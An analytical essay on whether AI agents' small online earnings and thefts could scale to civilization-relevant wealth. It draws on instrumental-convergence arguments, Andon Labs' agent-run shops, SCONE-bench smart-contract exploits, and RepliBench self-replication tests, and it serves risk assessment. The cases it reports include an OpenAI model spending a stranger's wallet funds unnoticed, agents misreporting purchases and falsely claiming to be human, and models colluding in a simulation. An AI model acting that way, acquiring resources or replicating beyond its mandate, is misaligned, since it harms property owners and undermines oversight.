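# Whether small-scale digital resource acquisition extrapolates to large scale

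## The step from small sums to large ones, and what it assumes

Digital resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power or accounts over a network, lawfully or not. AI agents can now do this. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings, and it usually consists of an AI model with tools and internet access. Agents have gained only modest sums on their own so far, but much of the writing on AI risk concerns agents with resources on the scale of states. It is an open question how far the modest sums are evidence that agents could gain enormous ones.

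An agent might net $1,000 a week online, after paying for its own computing, by doing freelance coding, trading on small price differences between exchanges, or running scams. There are sensible reasons to think an agent like this could one day command billions: it works around the clock, copying software is cheap, and it can reinvest what it earns. But $10 billion a year is about 190,000 times the agent's $52,000 a year, and these reasons don't account for what might happen as its income grows that much.

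Money becomes civilization-relevant at roughly $10 billion a year, meaning there is enough of it to change what states or the largest firms can do. A reasonable working range is $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. Both bounds are rough, and nothing below depends on their exact values.

### Why arguments about AI risk need large sums

The interest in agents and money goes back to a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that some means, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using "drives" to mean tendencies that appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against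 good players. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which it runs on, and money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. Since its goals contain nothing about the law, it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he also went further than Omohundro on how much an agent would want. He argued that even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, provided that it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

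Bostrom's main case for unlimited acquisition involves self-reproducing space probes. Once an agent has built and launched the first probe, acquiring another star system takes almost no further resources, so it is worth doing even if the system adds very little. In the same passage, Bostrom made exceptions for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources and for agents that compete with others of similar power, since either may find that further growth isn't worth the resources it takes. An agent earning money on today's internet could easily fall under both exceptions. Expansion by space probe gets easier with scale, and the main dispute is whether the same is true for an online agent or whether each additional dollar becomes harder to earn.

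The arguments that use the thesis also require an AI system to gain more than a little power. An agent with $52,000 a year has some power, but so do most people with a job. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note that existing AI systems have already caused deaths and contributed to misinformation, but that a system would likely need much greater power to cause a global catastrophe. They discuss why an AI system might seek power separately from why it might succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument includes a separate premise that the power-seeking of some misaligned systems will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.

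Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart two claims that Bostrom's wording joins, that power is useful and that agents will pursue it, and adds a third, much stronger one that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Usefulness.** Power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
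- **Catastrophic pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be richer, far fewer would rob a bank to do it, and very few want to run the world. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim. Some of his evidence is thin. He reports that the model GPT-4o refused when he suggested infecting everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research. A chat reply is weak evidence about what an agent will do over a long task. The first risk factor that the AI company Anthropic listed in its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public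 is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways. The distinction between the three claims holds regardless of this evidence.

All three leave open whether the system could succeed. The third includes the words "if successful", and the bank example assumes the robber escapes. Omohundro's robot has a motive to rob banks, but that doesn't tell us how many it could rob before someone caught it.

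The formal work on power-seeking has the same gap, and the mathematics makes it easy to see. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V\* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. In words, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there on average, leaving out what it gets for its current position. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state opens up at least the range of futures that another does, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They conjecture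 that far-sighted agents will therefore tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that a given agent acts on the rewards it has and not on shuffled versions of them. For the question of ability there is a simpler point. The map of which states lead to which is an input to the model. Someone who draws an arrow from "$1,000 a week" to "$10 billion a year" can go on to ask how many goals favor following it, but the theorem gives no help in deciding whether the arrow belongs on the map.

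### The inference in five premises

Written out, the argument for drawing that arrow looks like this:

1. The agent can gain modest sums.
2. It can repeat, enlarge or compound its method without the return collapsing.
3. Its growth goes unnoticed, or notice does not matter.
4. Those who notice cannot or will not stop it.
5. Rivals do not take the gains first.

Therefore the agent can reach civilization-relevant scale.

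The $1,000 a week is direct evidence for the first premise but hardly any evidence for the others. A trader who profits from a price gap between two exchanges narrows the gap with every trade, though at $1,000 a week the effect is too small to see. Ten victims of a scam may all keep quiet, but if there are ten thousand, some will speak up. A bank that ignores one odd account may investigate a thousand of them. And if a method needs only a widely available AI model, other people can use it too.

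Secrecy and toleration can substitute for each other, because an agent is stopped only if someone notices it and is both able and willing to stop it. A lawful business needs only toleration, because its bank, its customers and the tax office know about it and have no reason to shut it down. A thief usually needs a good deal of secrecy, at least until the money is out of reach. So the third and fourth premises do not both have to hold in full, which makes the argument somewhat stronger than it appears from a list of five requirements.

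The argument is also stronger than it looks because its premises do not have to hold for any single method. An agent could begin with freelance work, save up, and move on to something else when that work runs out, so showing that one market is too small does not show that all of them together are. But if the agent has to switch methods, the original evidence counts for less. Success at fixing bugs for $1,000 a week is decent evidence that an agent can fix more bugs, but poor evidence about whatever it would have to do to earn $10 million a week.

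It is more useful to ask at what sum each premise stops holding than to give each a probability and multiply. A single probability treats a premise as simply true or false, but an agent that grows without trouble to $50 million a year and then stalls has satisfied all five premises up to that sum. Multiplying also assumes that the premises are independent. Five premises at 80% each would then come to about 33%, but they are not independent, because a larger operation moves prices, draws attention and attracts imitators all at once.

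### How far apart the sums are

The table compares the agent with some larger flows of money. The figures for the shop and the criminal group are illustrative round numbers. Those for Anthropic and world output come from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), which takes the world output figure from the World Bank.

| Flow of money | Amount | Multiple of the agent's $1,000 a week |
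|---|---|---|
| The agent | $52,000 a year | 1 |
| A small shop taking $10,000 a week (illustrative) | $520,000 a year | 10 |
| A large criminal group (illustrative) | $1 billion a year | 19,000 |
| Bottom of the civilization-relevant range | $10 billion a year | 190,000 |
| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33 billion in nine months | 850,000 |
| Top of the civilization-relevant range | $1 trillion a year | 19 million |
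| World output, 2025 | $118 trillion a year | 2.3 billion |

The agent is one level below a corner shop. The next level above the shop is nearly 2,000 times higher, and most of the difficulty lies in that gap or above it. A company selling services over the internet can reach the higher levels, though. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million for the whole of 2023 and grew about 800-fold in under three years, but the company operated publicly, with contracts, investors and a legal identity.

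The agent's $1,000 is what remains after costs, while the shop's takings and Anthropic's revenue are counted before costs, and the difference can be huge. *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and had risen in value with the company. News reports also give Anthropic's annualized run rate, a projection of what it would take in over a year at its current pace. The run rate was $65 billion in July, according to *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (Gulf News, 2026).

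Income is a flow, measured per week or per year, while holdings are a stock, meaning the coins, shares or accounts that someone has at a given moment. People usually value holdings by multiplying the quantity by the last price. This can mislead badly, because somebody paid that price for only a small part of the total. Realizable value is what the owner would get by selling the whole holding.

Anthropic's filing gives an example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns or controls 245 million shares, Asianet Newsable reports. At the $74 a share that Mint assumes for the listing, they would be worth about $18 billion. Each founder plans to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering for $250 million, a little over 1% of a holding that size. The founders chose how much to sell, so the $250 million does not show what all 245 million shares would sell for. The $18 billion does not show this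 either, because buyers who will take 3.4 million shares at $74 may not take seventy times as many at the same price. For the same reason, a headline about an agent "worth" some sum in a token that few people trade deserves much more suspicion.

### Repeating, enlarging and compounding

The second premise includes three ways to grow. Suppose the agent makes its $1,000 a week by trading $50,000 of capital at a weekly return of 2%.

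Repeating means running more operations of the same size. Two hundred copies of the agent, each with its own $50,000, would net $200,000 a week if they did not interfere with one another. Reaching $10 billion a year would take about 190,000 copies.

Enlarging means making each operation bigger. One agent with $5 million would net $100,000 a week if the return stayed at 2%.

Compounding means reinvesting the proceeds. At 2% a week, the original $50,000 becomes about $140,000 after a year. The capital reaches $9.6 billion in a little under 12 years, and 2% a week on that sum is $10 billion a year. At 10% a week, reaching $9.6 billion takes about two and a half years. Compounding makes the inference feel compelling because the capital has to double fewer than 18 times, and each doubling looks much like the last.

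But compounding only funds growth. The reinvested money has to go into more operations or bigger ones, so whatever limits repeating or enlarging operations also limits compounding, and the 2% has to hold through all 18 doublings.

The number of copies needed to earn a large sum depends heavily on how quickly the return per copy shrinks. Suppose that with *n* copies running, each nets $1,000 × *n*^(−*a*) a week, where *a* measures how much the copies reduce one another's returns. The total is then $1,000 × *n*^(1−*a*) a week. If *a* is zero, about 190,000 copies are enough to net $10 billion a year. If *a* is 0.2, it takes about 4 million. At 0.5 it takes 37 billion, several for every person alive, and at 1 the total never rises above $1,000 a week however many copies run. Observing a single agent gives no information about *a*, because one raised to any power is one. Even a test with ten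 copies would barely distinguish between small values of *a*, since at *a* = 0.2 each copy would still net about $630.

### What happens to small results at scale

Economists who run field trials face a form of the same problem. A program works in a small study, a government adopts it for a city or a country, and the effect shrinks. Researchers call this "voltage drop". Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn from Experiments*, group its causes into three types: faulty statistical inference from the first results, participants who differ from the wider population, and circumstances that differ from those at scale.

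All three have counterparts for an agent. Journals favor striking results, so the first published effect tends to be too large, and likewise people post about the agent that made $1,000 and not about the forty that lost money. Trials attract the participants who stand to gain most, and an agent that can choose will start with the easiest customers or the worst-guarded accounts. Circumstances also change with scale. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues observe that a small study gets good inputs cheaply, because keen graduate students will run it in exchange for a recommendation letter and the office printer is free. A large program has to hire professional administrators and put its materials out to tender, so it pays more or settles for worse inputs. Free trial accounts and borrowed computing power are similarly cheap inputs for an agent working at small scale.

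The best measurement of the drop is in *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which assembled 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units". These are teams that try to change behavior with small adjustments, such as a reworded letter. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in the journals, which the low statistical power of the academic trials made worse. Differences in the kinds of nudge account for most of the rest. So most of the drop occurred because the published results from small trials overstated the effect, and comparatively little of it came from the increase in scale.

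The inference about the agent can therefore fail in two ways. The $1,000 a week may be luck, in which case the first premise is weaker than it looks. Or the agent may be able to earn that amount reliably but not much larger sums. More careful testing at the same small scale would resolve only the first doubt.

The comparison with trials also fails in a way that favors the agent. A policymaker cares about the effect per person because the program costs money for each person it reaches, whereas an agent seeking resources cares about the total. A nudge that moves 1.4% of 23 million people changes far more behavior than one that moves 8.7% of a few thousand. Similarly, if an agent's return per operation falls by five-sixths while its number of operations grows a thousandfold, its total return still grows more than 160-fold, as long as each operation covers its costs.

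An agent that fails to acquire small sums may still be able to acquire large ones. Some enterprises lose money until they are very big. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). In every earlier quarter, it would have failed a test that required an operating profit of $1,000 a week. Persuading investors to cover years of losses takes different skills from doing odd jobs at a profit, and so does large-scale theft. An agent too unreliable to keep a freelance client could still come across a poorly secured cryptocurrency wallet holding $100 million.

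## What AI agents have earned or taken so far

The agent that nets $1,000 a week is hypothetical, and most real agents with publicly reported results have done worse. Agents running lawful businesses have either lost money or made a little with a lot of help. Agents tested on theft have taken millions of dollars in simulation, but they barely covered their costs when researchers tried them on targets that nobody had robbed yet.

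### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Much of the evidence on lawful business comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real money and tools to find out where they fail. Andon Labs began with a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's office, where a version of Anthropic's Claude model, called Claudius, sold snacks and novelties to staff. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

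The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also got software for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. The business spread to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

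The sums were small. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI supervisor, Seymour Cash, which set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter. That is about $1,150 a week before costs, so even at that target, the business would have netted less than the hypothetical agent does.

Seymour Cash, the shop's supervisor, does not seem to have helped much. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This is some evidence against expecting to scale up by adding copies of an agent, since a copy is a poor check on the original. Anthropic helped the shop more by making Claudius look up prices and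 delivery times before quoting them.

People did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, and checked every purchase, because Claudius had no way to pay for anything itself. Claudius and its supervisor were ready to agree to a contract with a customer fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage.

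The customers were colleagues of the people running the experiment, and many had tired of haggling by the second phase. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who got their own machine, pushed harder and talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, doubted that a person could run the vending machine much better than the AI did. He said this in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but gave no profit figures. In a less successful trial described in the same article, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before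 the event. Petersson thinks the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. If he is right, an agent that expands its operation could run into trouble well before any market or bank limits it, although running a separate copy for each task might avoid this.

The next two businesses were harder, and both have lost money. Andon Labs opened a gift shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, or about $3,600 a week. But an SFGate reporter who visited in September found that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, which would be a loss of $40,000. The later loss should not be smaller unless the two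 figures cover different costs or somebody added money in between.

The rent is $7,500 a month, which could account for nearly all of the smaller loss and about half of the larger one. Even without rent, the shop would still lose money, because its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot.

Luna has a lot of human help too. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and that its staff approve significant purchases. The shop assistants legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. One of them said he more or less runs the shop while an AI holds a checklist, and another said she has to "boss the boss". Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and for months it reassured assistants who arrived late.

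Luna's store is not quite a fair test of whether an agent can make money, because Andon Labs was not trying very hard to make any. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to learn what Luna can and cannot handle. An owner who needed the income would have intervened long before the loss reached $40,000.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, with a budget of just over $21,000. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of the budget left. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, and some went on 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that the café doesn't use in any of its dishes. Mona handled a good deal of the administration by itself, including arranging electricity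 and internet, obtaining permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertising for baristas.

The Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had still not made a profit after seven months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A newer model did not make the café profitable. Mona had been throwing away unsold pastries over the summer, so it stopped ordering fresh food altogether, and hungry customers now walk out, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report by Kenh14.

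Some of the café's early sales probably came from curiosity, as visitors enjoyed picking up a telephone and talking to the manager. That novelty can sustain the first AI-run café in a city for a few weeks, but it wouldn't sustain the hundredth, so early sales at a business like this are a poor guide to what copies of it would earn.

The shop and the café are also weak evidence against the first premise, which concerns gains made over a network. An agent that sells software does not have to pay rent, buy rubber gloves or employ baristas. Petersson says that the agents are best suited to simple operations.

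### A simulated year of trading

Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, removes both the physical work and the human help. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, or $1,200 a week, which is close to what the hypothetical agent earns.

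The best models have been well short of the human estimate but improving. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 when it came out in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 three months later. In a version of the test where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two results because competition changes the prices and the customers.

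A low score here is stronger evidence against the agents than the café's losses, because agents in the simulation don't pay rent on a fashionable street or face journalists trying to break the machine. The simulation also rewards keeping affairs in order over many months, which is what a growing business needs most. However, nobody has tried the human strategy in a real lunchroom, and the $63,000 is Andon Labs' own estimate of what a good player could achieve in its simulation.

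### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal got much richer than any of these while doing hardly any business. It was a chatbot that posted on the social network X in 2024, supervised by its creator, the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger launched a cryptocurrency token inspired by the bot's jokes, people sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, and the bot promoted them to its followers. Within weeks, the tokens in existence had a total nominal value of more than $1 billion, and news stories were calling the bot a millionaire.

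The bot's wealth consisted of a gift and a token holding valued at the last trading price. The token later lost more than 90% of its peak value, so it was always doubtful how much the holding could be sold for. Ayrey, not the bot, kept control of the wallet. The case shows that an AI system can attract large sums by being interesting, but this is hard to repeat because people were paying attention to the first bot of its kind.

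### SCONE-bench and the theft of cryptocurrency

The most impressive figures concern theft. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and moves money according to its code. Anyone can read the ledger, and many contracts publish their source code. If the code has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take the money without having to persuade anyone. In November 2025 somebody stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting a mistake in how it rounded numbers.

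In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they copied the blockchain as it stood before the theft and gave an AI agent up to an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack. An attack counted only if the agent ended up with more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with. Agents had to sell any other tokens they stole, so the totals already include some of the price impact of selling. The attacks ran in simulation, so no real money moved.

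Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models may have read about the older thefts during training, so Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at the 34 contracts where the theft happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

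Two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million in total, $3.5 million of it from a single contract. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from the same contract because it attacked fewer of the places where the flaw exposed money. Skill therefore affected how much the agents took, but only where there was a lot to steal. Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount lost, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

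The agents had considerable help. The researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable, told each agent which one to attack, and supplied its source code and balances. They left out thefts that relied on stolen passwords or on deceiving people. They also gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, which on Ethereum was worth billions of dollars. This money was less of an advantage than it seems, because a real attacker can often borrow a large sum and repay it within the same transaction.

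A second experiment removed the biggest advantage, knowing that a flaw existed. On October 3, 2025, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Each model found two new flaws, and the attacks were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the average flaw was worth $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, a profit of $109.

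Others were after the same money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The researchers tried to warn the other contract's developers but got no reply. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

These agents made a total profit of $218, or about $8 a week, from six months of new contracts on one blockchain. People put more than nine million contracts on that blockchain in that time, but only 2,849 passed the researchers' filters, which kept tokens that had published source code, had traded in September, and had at least $1,000 available to trade against. To net $1,000 a week at the same profit per contract, an agent would have to scan about 13,000 such contracts a week, and only about 110 were appearing each week.

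The cost of finding flaws is falling fast, but even if running the model had been free, the agents would have made only $3,694, or about $140 a week, instead of $218. Better timing could have helped more, since one of the two flaws would have yielded nearly $19,000 at the contract's peak in June, compared with about $2,500 in October. More capable models would presumably also find flaws that these two models missed. These results do not set a firm limit on what an agent could take from new contracts, but they suggest that most of those contracts hold very little.

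### Extending the curve

Xiao and colleagues also plotted how much each model could take from the 2025 contracts against its release date. The total rose from about $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling roughly every 1.3 months. They expect the trend to flatten eventually. Arguments about AI often rest on curves like this one, so it is useful to consider what would happen if the trend continued.

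An amount that doubles every 1.3 months doubles about 9.2 times a year, which multiplies it by about 600. At that rate, $4.6 million would become about $2.8 billion after one year and $1.7 trillion after two. It would pass $10 billion, the bottom of the civilization-relevant range, after about 14 months.

There isn't that much money to steal. Financial applications on all blockchains held roughly $90 billion to $170 billion during 2025, according to the data site DefiLlama. The curve passes $130 billion after about 19 months, and by the end of the second year it reaches ten times the 2025 peak. Most of the money is also in contracts with no known flaw.

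The curve has to bend well before it reaches the total. Let *V* be the money in contracts with a flaw that somebody could exploit, and *p* the share of it that the agents are good enough to take. Their takings are then

*R* = *p* × *V*

When *p* is tiny, better models can double it repeatedly, and *R* doubles with it. But *p* cannot exceed one. Measured by number of contracts, the share that the agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56% in the year, which is nearly five doublings and leaves room for less than one more. At the old pace, *p* would reach one in about two months, and after that *R* could rise only if *V* did.

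The agents may have more room to improve when measured by the value they take. In one 2025 theft in the same collection, attackers took $9.6 million, more than twice what the agents took from all 19 contracts. A few contracts that valuable could keep the total rising for a while after the success rate levels off. But *V* depends on how much money people put into contracts and how many mistakes programmers make. Better models do not increase it, and they can also find those mistakes for the programmers.

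Later results from EVMbench, a similar test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published in February 2026, fit this pattern. GPT-5 exploited about a third of the flaws included in the test, and a model released about six months after GPT-5 exploited more than 70%. That is very fast progress, but the share cannot double again because less than 30% of the flaws remain.

The two large flaws also distort the growth rate. Without them, the agents' takings would have grown 74-fold, from about $5,000 to $370,000, doubling every 1.9 months. Another year at that rate gives $27 million, about a hundredth of the $2.8 billion projected with them included. Removing two contracts from the data changes the extrapolation by a factor of 100, so it deserves little weight, even before considering how much money is available to take.

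The $4.6 million is also a one-time amount rather than a yearly income. Agents could have taken it from contracts that human attackers emptied over several months of 2025, and the same contract can't be emptied repeatedly. To make a yearly income this way, an agent would need a steady supply of new flawed contracts with real money in them, and the sweep of 2,849 contracts found two small ones.

### Real wallets and identity checks

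Agents have also used other people's digital property outside simulations. OpenAI reported that in June 2026 one of its models spent test currency from a stranger's wallet. Test currency has no market value and lets developers try out software on a blockchain without risking money. OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

The model made no financial gain, but it spent worthless coins that belonged to someone else, and nobody at OpenAI knew for about three months. This delay doesn't show that a theft of real money would go unnoticed for as long, because people rarely keep a close watch on coins that have no value.

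AI agents have had more trouble keeping access to money than taking it. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and survive without human support. Gaining resources is one of the four areas it covers. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and many other financial services require of new customers, and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably.

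The institute judged that these models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own. But in December 2025 it reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

A real operation needs every step to succeed, so a high average success rate can hide one step that blocks the whole plan. Suppose a plan has six steps, and an agent always completes five of them but passes the sixth, an identity check, only 5% of the time. Its average success rate across the steps is 84%, but the plan works only 5% of the time. If identity checks are the only obstacle, a modest improvement at passing them, or help from a human accomplice with a passport, could greatly increase the agent's earnings.

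### Comparing the cases

The table puts the cases on a weekly scale where the figures allow it.

| Case | Result | Rough weekly rate | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two | Few loss-making weeks | $1,150 revenue target | Deliveries, approval of purchases, friendly customers |
| San Francisco shop | $40,000 to $62,000 lost in four to five months | $1,800 to $3,600 lost | Capital, lease, staff, approval of large purchases |
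| Stockholm café | No profit after seven months | Under 70 purchases on most weeks | Capital, baristas |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | About $8,000 at the end of a simulated year | About $150 | A simulated market |
| SCONE-bench, 19 known flaws | Up to $4.6 million, simulated | None, as each theft works once | Choice of targets, starting funds |
| SCONE-bench, 2,849 new contracts | $218 profit, simulated | About $8 | Filtering of targets, starting funds |

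No agent in the table has clearly earned $1,000 a week in the real world, after costs, without people doing part of the work for free. That free work matters more than the size of the sums, because a person who stocks one vending machine as a favor will not stock ten thousand, and an agent that had to pay that person might have no profit left.

Agents are improving quickly, however. Claudius went from selling at a loss to mostly profitable weeks in about half a year, with newer models, better tools and a few sensible rules. Over four generations of Claude, the successful attacks on smart contracts came to require about 70% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes and its owner pays for. At that pace, an agent that loses $50 a week today could well be making money next year without a new strategy. But a newer model doesn't guarantee better results, since the café's manager got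 one and the shelves still ended up empty.

Published cases probably understate what agents can already earn. Andon Labs and Anthropic set out to find failures and then wrote about them. Someone whose agent nets $5,000 a week has good reason to keep it quiet, because publicity would attract imitators, and someone who uses an agent to steal has even stronger reasons. Many people claim to have profitable agents, but few publish accounts that anyone could check. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering a research preview of Pion, the software behind its own businesses, which lets other people hand a company over to agents. If some of those companies publish their accounts, there should soon be better evidence about agents that have to pay their own costs.

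## Market depth: how much can be gained before prices move

Suppose an agent reliably makes $1,000 a week by trading. One obstacle to scaling this up is that each purchase slightly raises the price of the next.

Price impact is the price change that a trader's own order causes. Market depth is how much someone can buy or sell before the price moves noticeably against them. Capacity is the most money a method can absorb before its extra profit falls to zero.

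Market depth can be very different from market size, which people often quote instead. A company might be worth $10 billion while only $20 million of its shares trade on a normal day. Most of the shares belong to people who aren't willing to sell that day, so a buyer has to deal with those who are.

### The square-root law

Traders usually split a large order into small pieces and work through them over minutes or hours. On average, the whole order moves the price by about

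*I* = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the amount traded in that market per day, σ is the daily volatility (roughly how much the price moves in a day, as a percentage) and *Y* is a constant near 1. If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves its price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%.

The best evidence for this square-root law comes from Tokyo, where the stock exchange gave researchers records that link each order to a trading account. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of these records to estimate the exponent on *Q*, which would be 0.5 under the square-root law and 1 if impact grew in proportion to the order. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation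 of 0.071. Simulated prices that followed an exact square root also gave an average of 0.489, with nearly the same spread, so the small gap from 0.5 probably comes from the estimation method. *Y* averaged 0.84. For individual traders, the exponent was also close to 0.5, but *Y* averaged 1.5.

*The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tokyo records to investigate why prices move. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial large orders that no single trader had placed. These had the same impact as the real ones, which suggests that impact comes from the volume of trading and has little to do with who is behind it. The result is evidence against the view, held by many economists, that other traders adjust their prices because they suspect a large buyer of knowing something. If that view were right, an AI agent might reduce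 its impact by appearing to know nothing.

The evidence from Apple shares is more recent but much thinner. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, had no account labels and had to guess which trades belonged to the same order. With the exponent fixed at a half, 1,012 reconstructed orders gave a *Y* of 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for mixing up different traders' orders. When Vasaikar let the exponent vary, the estimate was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. One stock can't establish a general law, but the interval excludes impact that grows in proportion to order size.

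The law has also held outside the stock market. *Market Impact* (Said, 2022) lists estimates of the exponent between 0.4 and 0.6 from studies of shares, futures, options and bitcoin.

The law works less well for very small and very large orders. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 7.7 million orders from institutional investors in American shares and found that the law held fairly well between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. For somewhat smaller orders, impact was closer to proportional to order size. Above 10%, impact seemed to level off, but Bucci and colleagues think this is mostly because investors buy more when the price happens to fall. In Tokyo, most orders were between 0.1% and 1% of daily volume, and orders as large as 10% were rare.

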